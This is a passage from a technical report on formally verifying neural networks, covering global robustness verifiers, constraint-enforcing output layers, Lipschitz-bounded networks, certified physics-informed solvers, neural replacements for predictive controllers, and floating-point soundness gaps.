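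Two additions speed up the search. The first exploits similarities between the copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, every unit without a connection to that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the program needs to split on that unit's state only once. The second is an attack that starts from 10,000 inputs with a wide range of confidences and adjusts both the inputs and their perturbations. It quickly finds inputs that the network classifies confidently but whose classification a perturbation can change, which raises the lower limit.

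One experiment measured how confident a network must be that an image shows a 2 before blackening a three-by-three-pixel square at the centre can no longer change its answer to 3. Confidence was measured as a difference between class scores. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit, while the general verifier Marabou still had a gap of 86.6 between its upper and lower bounds. Methods that only test sampled images put the threshold at about a third of its true value, so anyone relying on them would have trusted many inputs that the square can make the network misclassify.

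Across all experiments, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. The networks had 20 to 2,077 units and classified MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The guarantees cover every possible image, but many of the perturbations, such as a black square or a change in brightness, are much more limited than arbitrary changes to every pixel.

### Bounding the difference between two copies

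For the spike network, a verifier can get a much tighter bound by tracking the difference between copies. If two inputs in $[0,1]$ differ by at most 0.05, interval bounds put each copy's output between −24 and 24, which allows a difference of 48. But a ReLU never increases the difference between its inputs, so each unit's output differs by at most 0.05 between the copies. Multiplying these differences by the absolute output weights and summing gives a bound of $(16+32+16)\times0.05=3.2$, compared with a true maximum of 0.8.

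Athavale and colleagues built this idea into a verifier called TwoSafe. It represents each set of values as a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. TwoSafe computes the effect of a linear layer on a zonotope exactly, but each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative adds a vector to account for approximation error. TwoSafe tracks three zonotopes together through the layers, one for each of the two copies of the network and one for the difference between their values.

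The starting zonotopes must contain exactly the right pairs. For one input between 0 and 1 and a perturbation of at most 0.1, TwoSafe writes

$$x=0.5+0.45\,a+0.05\,b,\qquad y=0.5+0.45\,a+0.05\,c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each lie between −1 and 1. The shared $a$ moves both inputs together, and $b$ and $c$ separate them by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved with a proof assistant that this covers every allowed pair and no others. If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe halves the range of $a$, $b$ or $c$. Cutting $[0,1]$ in half for both copies would be unsound, because it would miss pairs on either side of the cut.

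The tested thresholds were 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, with a time limit of two hours. The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved. Perturbations are in the networks' scaled units.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Perturbation | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% (1.5 s) | 60% (2 s) |
| Particle detection at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% (0.7 s) | 80% (58 s) |
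| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% (6,742 s) | 60% (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% (1.4 s) | 60% (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% (2.5 s) | 90% (11 s) |

The activity-recognition network classifies what a person is doing, such as walking or standing, from 561 sensor measurements. The proof covers every combination of values from −1 to 1, including combinations that no sensor would produce. A grid with only two values per input would have about $10^{169}$ points over this domain. With the larger perturbation of 0.01, which is half a percent of each input's range, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the two-sided property at a threshold of 60% and could neither prove nor refute the property at 70% or 80%.

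The activity network was among the easiest to verify, even though it has the most inputs. None of its proofs required splitting, while the two-sided proof for ACAS Xu at 60% took 168,798 splits. The activity network was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero and is known to make verification easier. The ACAS Xu network is also deeper, so approximation errors can grow through more layers.

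The ACAS Xu results are the weakest in the table. They cover only the region used in the earlier repairs, where intruders are distant and slow, which is about 0.02% of the full input box. They may also be vacuous. TwoSafe checks the centres of its zonotopes for witnesses and found them for every network except this one, and without a witness the proofs are no evidence that the network is robust. A confidence above 60% requires the winning score to lead by more than 0.405, but the ACAS Xu scores approximate values from a lookup table and were never meant as inputs to softmax, so their lead may never be that large.

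### Splitting on differences

SABRE, a verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, applies branch and bound to the difference between two copies of the network. It bounds the change in one output rather than using a confidence threshold. It splits on which copy has the larger input to a ReLU, instead of on whether a single ReLU is on or off.

Suppose the difference entering a ReLU lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The linear bounds then allow an outgoing difference of 0.025 even when the incoming difference is zero. Considering positive and negative differences separately removes this error, because the outgoing difference always lies between zero and the incoming one. But the sign of the difference does not determine whether either ReLU is on, so SABRE can split on every sign without reaching a result, which makes it incomplete.

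They tested it on 817 problems. RaVeN is an earlier method that uses bounds without splitting. The table shows how many of the problems RaVeN solved, and how many more each kind of splitting solved. For splits on single ReLUs, the table gives the result of the better of two versions. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

| Data | Units | Problems | Bounds alone | Added by splits on differences | Added by splits on single ReLUs |
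|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE and the initial bounds together solved 319 problems, or 39%. Splitting on differences worked better than splitting on single ReLUs on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the result depended on the perturbation size. With changes of 1/256 per pixel, splits on single ReLUs solved 16 problems and splits on differences solved 5. With changes of 3/256, splits on single ReLUs solved 4 and splits on differences solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the exception to the larger number of ReLUs that can switch in the CIFAR-10 network. They suggest combining both kinds of split in future work.

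Although the paper calls all these properties global robustness, only the ACAS Xu problems use operating ranges as the domain. For the image problems, both inputs must lie within a small cube around one chosen image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In this report's terms, the image properties are relational constraints on neighbourhoods, so the result for the network with 9,518 units does not cover a whole image domain.

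### The sizes that verifiers can handle

For ordinary properties in small neighbourhoods, verifiers can handle much larger networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million units. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about four gigabytes, and the bounds need more space. They divided the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. They also completed a proof of a standard test problem about the neighbourhood of an image for a large residual network trained on CIFAR-100.

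TwoSafe has proved relational properties over a whole domain for networks with up to 500 ReLUs, and VHAGaR has computed ranges for the threshold on networks with up to 2,077 units. Both figures depend heavily on the network and the perturbation, as the contrast between ACAS Xu and activity recognition shows. The only classifier of colour photographs among these whole-domain results is a CIFAR-10 network with 664 units. Verifiers still prove robustness for larger image classifiers one neighbourhood at a time.

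## Network designs that satisfy a constraint for every input

For some constraints, engineers can add a final layer that turns any numbers it receives into outputs that satisfy the constraint. The constraint then holds for every input and every setting of the weights, and engineers only have to verify the final layer rather than the whole network.

The limit $f(x)\le1$ takes one extra ReLU unit:

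$$g(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-f(x)),$$

which is the smaller of $f(x)$ and 1. On the spike network from the first section, this cuts off the top of the spike between 0.1875 and 0.3125 and changes nothing else. The limit already holds before training starts, so enforcing it takes no data.

### Correcting outputs under linear constraints

Some constraints involve several outputs and depend on the input. Suppose that two outputs share a budget $x$, so that $y_1+y_2\le x$. The general form of such a constraint is $a(x)\cdot y\le b(x)$, and the permitted point nearest to a raw output $f(x)$ is

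$$P(f)(x)=f(x)-\frac{a(x)}{\|a(x)\|^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a(x)\cdot f(x)-b(x)\big).$$

The ReLU term equals the excess over the limit, or zero if there is none. For example, if $x=2$, $a=(1,1)$ and the raw output is $(2,1)$, then the excess is $3-2=1$ and $\|a\|^2=2$. The layer therefore subtracts 0.5 from each output and returns $(1.5,0.5)$, which adds up to the limit of 2.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this to several constraints at once. The rows of a matrix $A(x)$ hold the coefficients, and each row has a lower limit in $b^l(x)$ and an upper limit in $b^u(x)$. Leaving out the $x$, the corrected output is

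$$P(f)=f+A^{+}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l-Af)-\mathrm{ReLU}(Af-b^u)\big],\qquad A^{+}=A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Since $AA^{+}$ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by $A$ shows that each row that violated a limit now equals that limit, and every other row keeps its value.

The formula requires $A(x)$ to have full row rank at every input, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so there cannot be more rows than outputs. If the constraint $y_1\le3$ is added to the example, the raw output $(2,1)$ already satisfies it, so the correction has to leave $y_1$ at 2, and the result is $(2,0)$. This satisfies both constraints but is further from the raw output than $(1.5,0.5)$. If $y_2\le3$ is added as well, there are three rows for two outputs, so the rows cannot be independent and $AA^{\top}$ has no inverse. Using the general pseudoinverse instead gives about $(1.67,0.67)$,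 whose sum of 2.33 exceeds the budget.

The correction is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train the network through it. In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 samples between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them on the interval from −2 to 2. A network with a penalty for violations at the samples broke the constraints by up to 3.70 and had a squared error of 2.36, compared with 1.85 for a network with no penalty. HardNet had no violations and a squared error of 0.16. Much of HardNet's advantage probably comes from the constraints, which provide information about the target function where there are no samples.

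In a second task, controllers steered a vehicle around two obstacles. The penalty-trained controller violated the safety constraints. HardNet never did, but its average cost was 8% higher.

### Extensions from 2026

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit on the number of linear constraints. If the raw output breaks a constraint, the layer computes, for each small enough subset of the constraints, a point where every constraint in the subset holds with equality. It discards the points that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. At least one point remains if any permitted output exists, because every non-empty region with flat sides has a face, edge or corner that some subset of its constraints defines completely.

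In the example with three constraints, there are six subsets of one or two constraints. Three of the resulting points are permitted: $(1.5,0.5)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$. The layer returns the first. (A second network can also shift each point along its face, which this example leaves out.)

The number of subsets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. In a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs, a penalty-trained network took about a millisecond, and a conventional solver took 26 seconds. The penalty-trained network satisfied none of the equations exactly, but its largest error was only 0.027, and an uncorrected output almost never satisfies an equation exactly.

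Zhao and colleagues also trained a controller for a robot that had to avoid three obstacles. CAffNet satisfied every constraint, but its cost was about twice that of the penalty-trained controller, which violated 2.6% of the constraints. When they instead trained an ordinary network and added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle.

Nonlinear constraints usually have no formula for the nearest permitted point. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current output, takes a HardNet-like step, and repeats. A small damping term shortens the steps and lets the output move off the boundaries of constraints that it already satisfies. For the constraint $y^2\le1$ and a raw output of 2, the undamped steps give 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. The violation shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

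Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation falls below any chosen tolerance if the constraints are smooth enough and the violation has a nonzero slope wherever a constraint is broken. The second condition fails at the centre of an obstacle. For example, if the constraint is $y^2\ge1$ and the raw output is 0, the slope is zero and the output doesn't move. An output is unlikely to land exactly at the centre, but the guaranteed rate of progress is very low near it. In their experiment, a network planned ten steps of a vehicle's path around an obstacle. After 500 correction steps, the largest error in the equations of motion was still 0.058, compared with 0.209 for a network trained with a penalty.

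*SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) handles second-order cone constraints, which have the form $\|Ay+b\|\le c\cdot y+d$. Friction imposes such a constraint on a robot's finger, which slips if the sideways force exceeds the friction coefficient times the force pressing on the object. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the network's raw output presses with 2 newtons and pushes sideways with 3, the finger would slip, because friction can resist only 1 newton. SOC-Net changes the output to press with 4 newtons and push sideways with 2, which friction can resist.

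The method behind SOC-Net assumes that each constraint can be satisfied at every input and that the constraints are separable, meaning that a single output can achieve any combination of corrections to the individual constraints. Some cases require solving an equation with one unknown, but the layer places even an approximate solution on the boundary of the permitted set, so stopping early does not cause a violation. With four fingers and 4,096 test cases, the penalty-trained network violated a friction limit in 0.19% of cases. SOC-Net's largest violation was a rounding error, but its forces matched the requested ones slightly less well (squared error of 0.0026, compared with 0.0023).

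| Design | Constraints | Assumption at every input | Guarantee | Result, with the penalty-trained network's in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | linear, at most one two-sided constraint per output | independent rows, compatible limits | exact | largest violation 0 (3.70) |
| CAffNet | any number of linear constraints | a permitted output exists | exact | largest error in an equation 0 (0.027) |
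| HardNet++ | nonlinear | a permitted output exists, smoothness, usable slopes | to a tolerance | largest obstacle violation 0.006 (0.045) |
| SOC-Net | second-order cone | satisfiable and separable | exact, up to rounding | cases with a violation 0% (0.19%) |

All four corrections become difficult when the permitted set consists of separate pieces, as with the constraint "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right". *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) trains a classifier to choose one of the pieces and then moves the output to the nearest point in it. This guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint exactly, provided at least one piece is non-empty at every input.

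### Reordering a classifier's scores

Most ACAS Xu properties restrict the order of the scores rather than their values. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, built a layer for constraints of this kind. Each constraint has a condition on the input, such as a box of distances and angles, and a requirement on the order. The layer works as follows:

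1. Find the constraints whose input condition holds, and return the scores unchanged if they satisfy all of those requirements.
2. Otherwise, look for a set of comparisons that would satisfy the requirements without contradicting itself, preferably one that lets the current top class stay on top.
3. Rearrange the existing score values to fit those comparisons.
4. If no order is possible, give no answer.

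Suppose the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, the highest score wins, and the first class, "clear of conflict", must not come last. The layer can reorder the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which keeps the second class on top and moves "clear of conflict" to third. Leino and colleagues prove that the layer changes the top class only when no permitted order would keep it on top. The layer therefore cannot turn a correct classification into a wrong one if the constraints never rule out the correct answer.

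They compared the layer with ART, which trains a new network until sound bounds prove that it meets the constraints. Both methods made all 45 ACAS Xu networks safe. The self-correcting networks had an accuracy of 100%, against about 94% for ART. However, the ART figure matches what Lin and colleagues reported without splitting the regions, when three networks remained unproved. With splitting, ART's accuracy was about 96%, so the real gap is about four points.

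The original networks supplied the test labels, so an accuracy of 100% means only that the layer never changed the winning advisory at a test point. Correcting a violation of some of the properties requires changing the winning advisory, but the test points happened to include no such violations.

On the collision-detection task, the layer satisfied all 500 constraints, while ART satisfied 481. These are neighbourhood constraints, so the layer only has to check whether an input lies in one of the 500 boxes and override the network if necessary. It does not correct the network in the neighbourhoods of other inputs. Its corrections also stop at the edge of an ACAS Xu region. If a property applies up to 1,800 feet, the network may still give the advice at 1,801 feet that the layer corrects at 1,800.

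The layer must run every time the network does. It added 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with 24 million parameters. The delay depends on the constraints and the number of classes, but hardly at all on the network's size.

### Monotone networks

A layer that corrects one output at a time does not generally guarantee a relational constraint such as monotonicity, because detecting a violation requires comparing the outputs for two different inputs.

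The design of the whole network can guarantee monotonicity. If every unit is a ReLU and no weight is negative, no unit's output can fall as an input rises, and neither can any sum of those outputs. This rule excludes the spike network, whose output comes back down because of a weight of −32.

Banning negative weights also excludes many useful functions. In a ReLU network with one input and no negative weights, the slope of the output never decreases as the input grows, because each unit that switches on adds to it. Such a network cannot represent a function that rises and then levels off, such as $\min(x, 1)$. Joseph Sill's design from the late 1990s solves this by taking maxima and minima of linear functions with positive slopes. These operations preserve monotonicity, and Sill proved that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain.

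Another design starts from a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which means its slope stays between $-L$ and $L$, and adds $Lx$ to its output. The slope of the sum therefore cannot be negative. For example, adding $16x$ to the spike network changes its slopes from 0, 16, −16 and 0 to 16, 32, 0 and 16.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks. The usual method limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A chain of layers can stretch that distance by at most the product of the layers' maximum stretch factors, so if no layer increases distances, neither does the network. A linear layer's maximum stretch factor is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A ReLU never increases distances.

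The product can be far larger than the true constant for a network that was not built this way. For the spike network, the product is about 68 and the true constant is 16. Dividing the output by 68 would bring the bound down to 1, but the steepest slope would be only 0.24. Researchers therefore design layers that let the steepest slope come closer to the limit, and they apply the limit during training.

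The limit also gives every single input a certificate of robustness. If the winning score leads by $m$ and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean distance, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the class. The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because the same perturbation can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up. With $L=1$ and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35. Computing it takes one run of the network, while the complete verification of certified image classifiers described earlier took hundreds of hours.

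Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build this check into the classifier by adding the "not robust here" class described earlier. If $K_i$ limits the slope of score $y_i$ and class $j$ is winning, the extra class has the score

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\,\big(y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The extra class's score is the highest value that any rival could reach relative to the winner within a distance $\varepsilon$. If the winner scores 0.9, its rival scores 0.4, and both slopes are limited to 1, the extra class scores 0.8 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, so the winning class remains the answer. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the extra class scores 1.0 and becomes the answer instead.

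Two inputs at most $2\varepsilon$ apart therefore cannot receive different ordinary classes. The point halfway between them lies within $\varepsilon$ of both, so it would have to belong to both classes. This guarantee holds for any weights, but a network with poor weights may output "not robust" for every input. A standard loss discourages this during training because "not robust" is never the correct label. On MNIST, the trained network correctly classified and certified 63% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58.

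Separate slope limits at different points let a network be steep between the classes and flat near the data. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove that a single limit for the whole domain can, in principle, certify the same points. If one classifier is certifiably robust at a finite set of points using a separate slope limit for each, there is another that gives the same answers at those points and is certifiable with one global limit. Their construction uses the distance to the boundary between the classes as the score, because this distance has the same slope everywhere. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network.

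Accuracy on colour photographs is still low. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales these networks to a billion parameters and reports the best results on nearly every measure for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The exception is certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, where a 2022 model by Prach and Lampert leads with 49.0%. That model classifies 71.6% of unchanged images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, the 2025 model BRONet had reached 41.2% accuracy on unchanged images and 12.1% certified accuracy at the largest radius. These radii limit the total Euclidean length of a perturbation, so the figures are not comparable with certified accuracies for a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

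### What the designs require and what they give up

A correction layer needs the constraint as a formula that it can evaluate at each input, so it cannot enforce a requirement such as labelling every picture of a car correctly. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their guarantee covers only the constraints the engineer has specified. It does not show that the specified constraints are complete or that the equations describing the robot are accurate.

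Every input must also have at least one output that satisfies the constraints. If the two outputs that share the budget $x$ may not be negative, for example, no pair of outputs satisfies the constraints when $x=-1$. A self-correcting network then gives no answer. Leino and colleagues consider this better than silently breaking a rule, but an aircraft still needs an advisory. The engineer must either prove separately that every input in the domain has a permitted output or provide a fallback.

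A network with a built-in constraint cannot represent functions that violate it, and critics also worry about this loss. The network can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraint on a bounded domain if it enforces the constraint by moving its output to the nearest point of a convex set. Ordinary networks can already approximate any such function, and the correction never moves the output further from the target, because the target lies in the set and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in it.

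HardNet does not always move the output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, so Min and Azizan need a weaker bound. They prove that the correction multiplies the error by at most $1+2\|A^{+}\|\|A\|$, which is enough for universal approximation if $A$ is continuous and the domain is closed and bounded. But this factor can be large when two constraints are nearly parallel. For example, if the constraints are $y_1\le0$ and $y_1+0.01y_2\le0$, the target is $(0,-1)$ and the raw output is $(0.01,-1)$, then the raw output is wrong by 0.01 and breaks the first constraint. HardNet reduces $y_1$ to 0 while keeping $y_1+0.01y_2$ unchanged, which moves the output to $(0,0)$ and increases the error to 1. Zhao and colleagues also prove universal approximation for their design, as do Oh and colleagues for theirs.

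These theorems show that good weights exist, but training may not find them. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, point out that a correction to the boundary sends many raw outputs to the same point. In the budget example, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$ both become $(1.5,0.5)$. Moving the raw output along the line between them doesn't change the loss, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Their layer instead shrinks all raw outputs smoothly towards a chosen point inside the permitted set, so that different raw outputs always give different results. However, it can never return a point on the boundary, where the best solution to a problem with limited resources often lies.

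An output can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. If the best division of the budget is $(0,1)$, then $(1.5,0.5)$ is a poor choice even though the constraints permit it. When the self-correcting layer has to replace "clear of conflict" on ACAS Xu, it has no information about which turn is safer. Lipschitz certificates have the same limit. Brau and colleagues note that a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

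## Case studies: equation solvers and verified networks in deployment

A differential equation is a constraint on the whole domain, because a solution must satisfy it at every time and place. Physics-informed neural networks approximate such solutions, but they are trained to satisfy the equation only at sampled points. This makes them a good test of what a guarantee over the whole domain adds.

### Physics-informed networks

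Take the equation $u'(t)=-u(t)$ with $u(0)=1$, which describes radioactive decay. A physics-informed network $u_\theta$ takes a time $t$ and outputs an estimate of $u(t)$. Its residual,

$$r(t)=u_\theta'(t)+u_\theta(t),$$

is zero wherever the estimate satisfies the equation. Training picks a finite set of times and reduces the average of $r(t)^2$ at those times, together with the squared error at $t=0$. It needs no solved examples. The main attraction is speed. For an equation about pollutants in groundwater, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, report that a trained network answers in 2.7 milliseconds and a conventional solver in about a minute.

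The bump from the section on theory is a problem here too, even though this loss also depends on derivatives. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that a smooth bump can change the answer at any unsampled interior point by any amount without changing the training loss. A particular network may be unable to represent such a bump, but the loss alone cannot rule it out.

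Taking more samples does not by itself guarantee a small error between them. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons et al., 2026) shows this with the trivial equation $f(x)=0$ on $[0,1]$ and a sequence of candidate solutions. The $n$th candidate is 0 at every multiple of $1/n$, climbs steeply on either side, and equals 1 across nearly all of the gap between neighboring multiples. If the samples are the multiples of $1/n$, the training loss is zero for every $n$, but the largest error is always 1.

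### Certified residuals

Eiras and colleagues built ∂-CROWN, a program that, after training, computes sound bounds on the residual over the whole domain. The residual contains derivatives of the network, which ordinary verifiers do not bound. By the chain rule, these derivatives are products of weights and slopes of the activation functions, so ∂-CROWN can bound them layer by layer. It then repeatedly splits the domain, each time choosing the part where the certified bound is furthest from the sampled values.

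The table shows the largest squared residual for each of four equations in one space dimension and time. Burgers' equation describes a simplified fluid, Schrödinger's a quantum system, Allen–Cahn the separation of metals in an alloy, and diffusion–sorption the spread of pollutants in groundwater.

| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of a million samples | Certified upper bound | Days to certify |
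|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3 |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 |

The true maximum lies between the largest value found with a million samples and the certified bound. For diffusion–sorption, sampling 10,000 points missed a squared residual about 19,000 times as large as the largest one found, evidently because it was in a small region. This is consistent with the sampling theory. If a tester had set a limit of 0.01 in advance and all 10,000 random samples had fallen below it, the test would have shown only that the squared residual exceeds the limit on at most 0.14% of the domain (with $\delta=0.000001$).

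The proofs were slow even though each problem has only two inputs and the networks have between 160 and 500 hidden units. Eiras and colleagues ran everything on a laptop and used two million splits per residual. For Burgers' equation, training the network took 13 minutes, but the bound was still 13.0 after almost three hours of verification. Plain interval bounds had only come down to 2,780 by then.

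### From the residual to the error

A bound on the residual does not determine how far the answer is from the true solution, which is what a user wants to know. In the decay equation, if the residual is at most 0.001 everywhere and the starting value is exact, the error never exceeds 0.001, because decay shrinks earlier errors. For the equation $u'=u$ with $u(0)=0$, the true solution is zero, but the function $0.001(e^t-1)$ has a residual of exactly 0.001 at every time and reaches 22 at $t=10$.

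A large residual can also do little harm if it occurs only in a narrow region. In the decay equation, a residual of 3 over an interval of length 0.001 shifts the solution by at most 0.003. The Allen–Cahn network in the table may be an example, since its mean error is only 0.0079. Eiras and colleagues give no formal link between residual and error, but they found that the largest sampled residual and the largest sampled error were correlated during training on Burgers' equation.

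Mukherjee and colleagues supply the link under a stability assumption. The equation must have a unique solution $u$, and there must be a known constant $C_0$ such that

$$\max|u_\theta-u|\ \le\ C_0R,$$

where $R$ is a certified limit on the residual and on the errors in the starting and boundary values. Someone has to derive $C_0$ mathematically for each type of equation. Poisson's equation on the unit square, with the solution fixed at zero on the edges, shows what this involves. The function $x(1-x)/2$ has second derivative −1 and peaks at 1/8, and comparing the error with a multiple of it shows that the error is at most an eighth of the largest residual, plus the largest error on the boundary. The verifier certified a residual of 0.0321 and a boundary error of 0.000017, so the solution is off by at most 0.00403. The network's actual error was 0.0018, and the true solution peaks at about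 0.05.

For a wave equation and a version of Allen–Cahn, the certified bounds were likewise about twice the error against a reference solution. They were much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables, where the larger of the two bounds was 54 to 363 times the reference error even over a single unit of time.

If no certified residual is available, Mukherjee and colleagues take the largest sampled residual and add an allowance for how much the residual can change between samples, much like the grid argument in the section on theory. Training must then limit how steep the network can be, which rules out the function that jumps between 0 and 1. For a differential equation, training must also limit how quickly the derivatives in the residual can change, because a function with a small slope can still have a second derivative that changes rapidly.

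Anwer and colleagues restrict what the network can output. Their network gives values at the corners of a mesh, as a conventional finite-element solver does, and linear interpolation fills in the rest. Standard numerical analysis can then bound the error at a chosen point. For a single linear problem, the full correction reproduces the conventional solver's answer, so the network has no advantage. They recommend the method for families of related problems, where one trained network can handle many different loads or shapes.

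### A neural replacement for a predictive controller

Stability plays a similar part in control. A predictive controller solves an optimisation problem to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again from the new state. It can enforce limits on the system, but repeating the optimisation may be too slow on cheap hardware. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) replace such a controller with a small network and try to preserve its guarantees.

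They first design the predictive controller to keep the system within its limits even if every command is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. They then need to show that the network's command is within $\varepsilon$ of the controller's command at every state in the operating region. Suppose the nearest training state is at a distance $d$. If the network's error there is at most $\varepsilon_D$, and the controller and the network have Lipschitz constants $L_C$ and $L_N$, then

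$$\text{error}\ \le\ \varepsilon_D+(L_C+L_N)\,d.$$

This is the grid argument again, applied to the difference between the network and the controller.

The main example is a simulated chemical reactor. Its state is four concentrations, which must each stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre, and the command is the concentration of one ingredient in the feed. Alsmeier and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, a tenth of the command's range. With $\varepsilon_D=0.01$, $L_C=3.15$ and $L_N=3.5$, no state may be more than 0.006 from a training state. The guarantee covers the states from which the controller can always keep the concentrations within their limits, roughly 31% of the box on their initial grid.

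Covering this region took 6,417,883 training states. The controller takes 20.7 milliseconds on average to compute a command, so computing the correct commands for all of these states takes about 37 hours on one processor thread. Halving the permitted distance would require about 16 times as many states, because the region is four-dimensional. The finished network takes 0.59 milliseconds per command, 35 times faster than the controller it replaces. In 100 simulated runs it violated no limits, and its largest deviation from the controller was 0.00086.

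The proof depends on some estimates. The network's Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound computed from the weights, but the controller's constant comes from slopes measured at 10,000 states, so the real one could be larger. Because the network fitted the training states more closely than required, with a largest error of 0.0014, the proof would still work if the controller's constant were as high as 4.58, or 45% above the estimate. The boundary of the operating region also came from a grid. The controller's command can jump at certain states, and the theorem needs a training state on the same side of any jump. Alsmeier and colleagues state this as a condition, and a dense set of training states does not ensure it.

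Tolerating errors also makes the controller more cautious. In a second example, the controller plans a drone's vertical motion 30 steps ahead, allowing for errors that grow at each step. By the end of the plan, the usable range of altitudes has shrunk by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%.

### Proofs that fail on the running program

The reactor proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, as most verifiers do. The deployed program rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

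$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,\qquad(16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)+1=1.$$

In the 64-bit format both results are 1. A unit in a neural network adds up many terms, and a processor that splits the work between parallel threads may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether verifiers account for rounding in the deployed program. They altered a digit classifier so that it works normally under some number formats and orders of addition and gives wrong answers under others. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every one missed the fault in at least two of the altered networks. Several of the verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-number output. The deployed program's output can lie outside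 those bounds.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of operations. This is feasible for a fixed program on fixed hardware. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst order, which they suspect is NP-hard.

For networks that nobody has tampered with, a margin offers some protection against rounding errors. If a proof shows that the exact output stays below its limit by more than the total rounding error, the deployed output stays below the limit too. Adding $n$ numbers in the 32-bit format, in any order, causes an error of at most about $n\times6\times10^{-8}$ times the sum of their absolute values, which is 0.006 for 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100. But later layers can magnify the errors, and the sum of absolute values is large in networks where large terms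 cancel, as in the spike network.

Some properties leave no margin for rounding error. The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, always increases with $x$ in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to 0.93749994 at $x\approx15.000003$. A network of SoftSign units could therefore be proved monotone over the real numbers and still not be monotone when it runs as a program.

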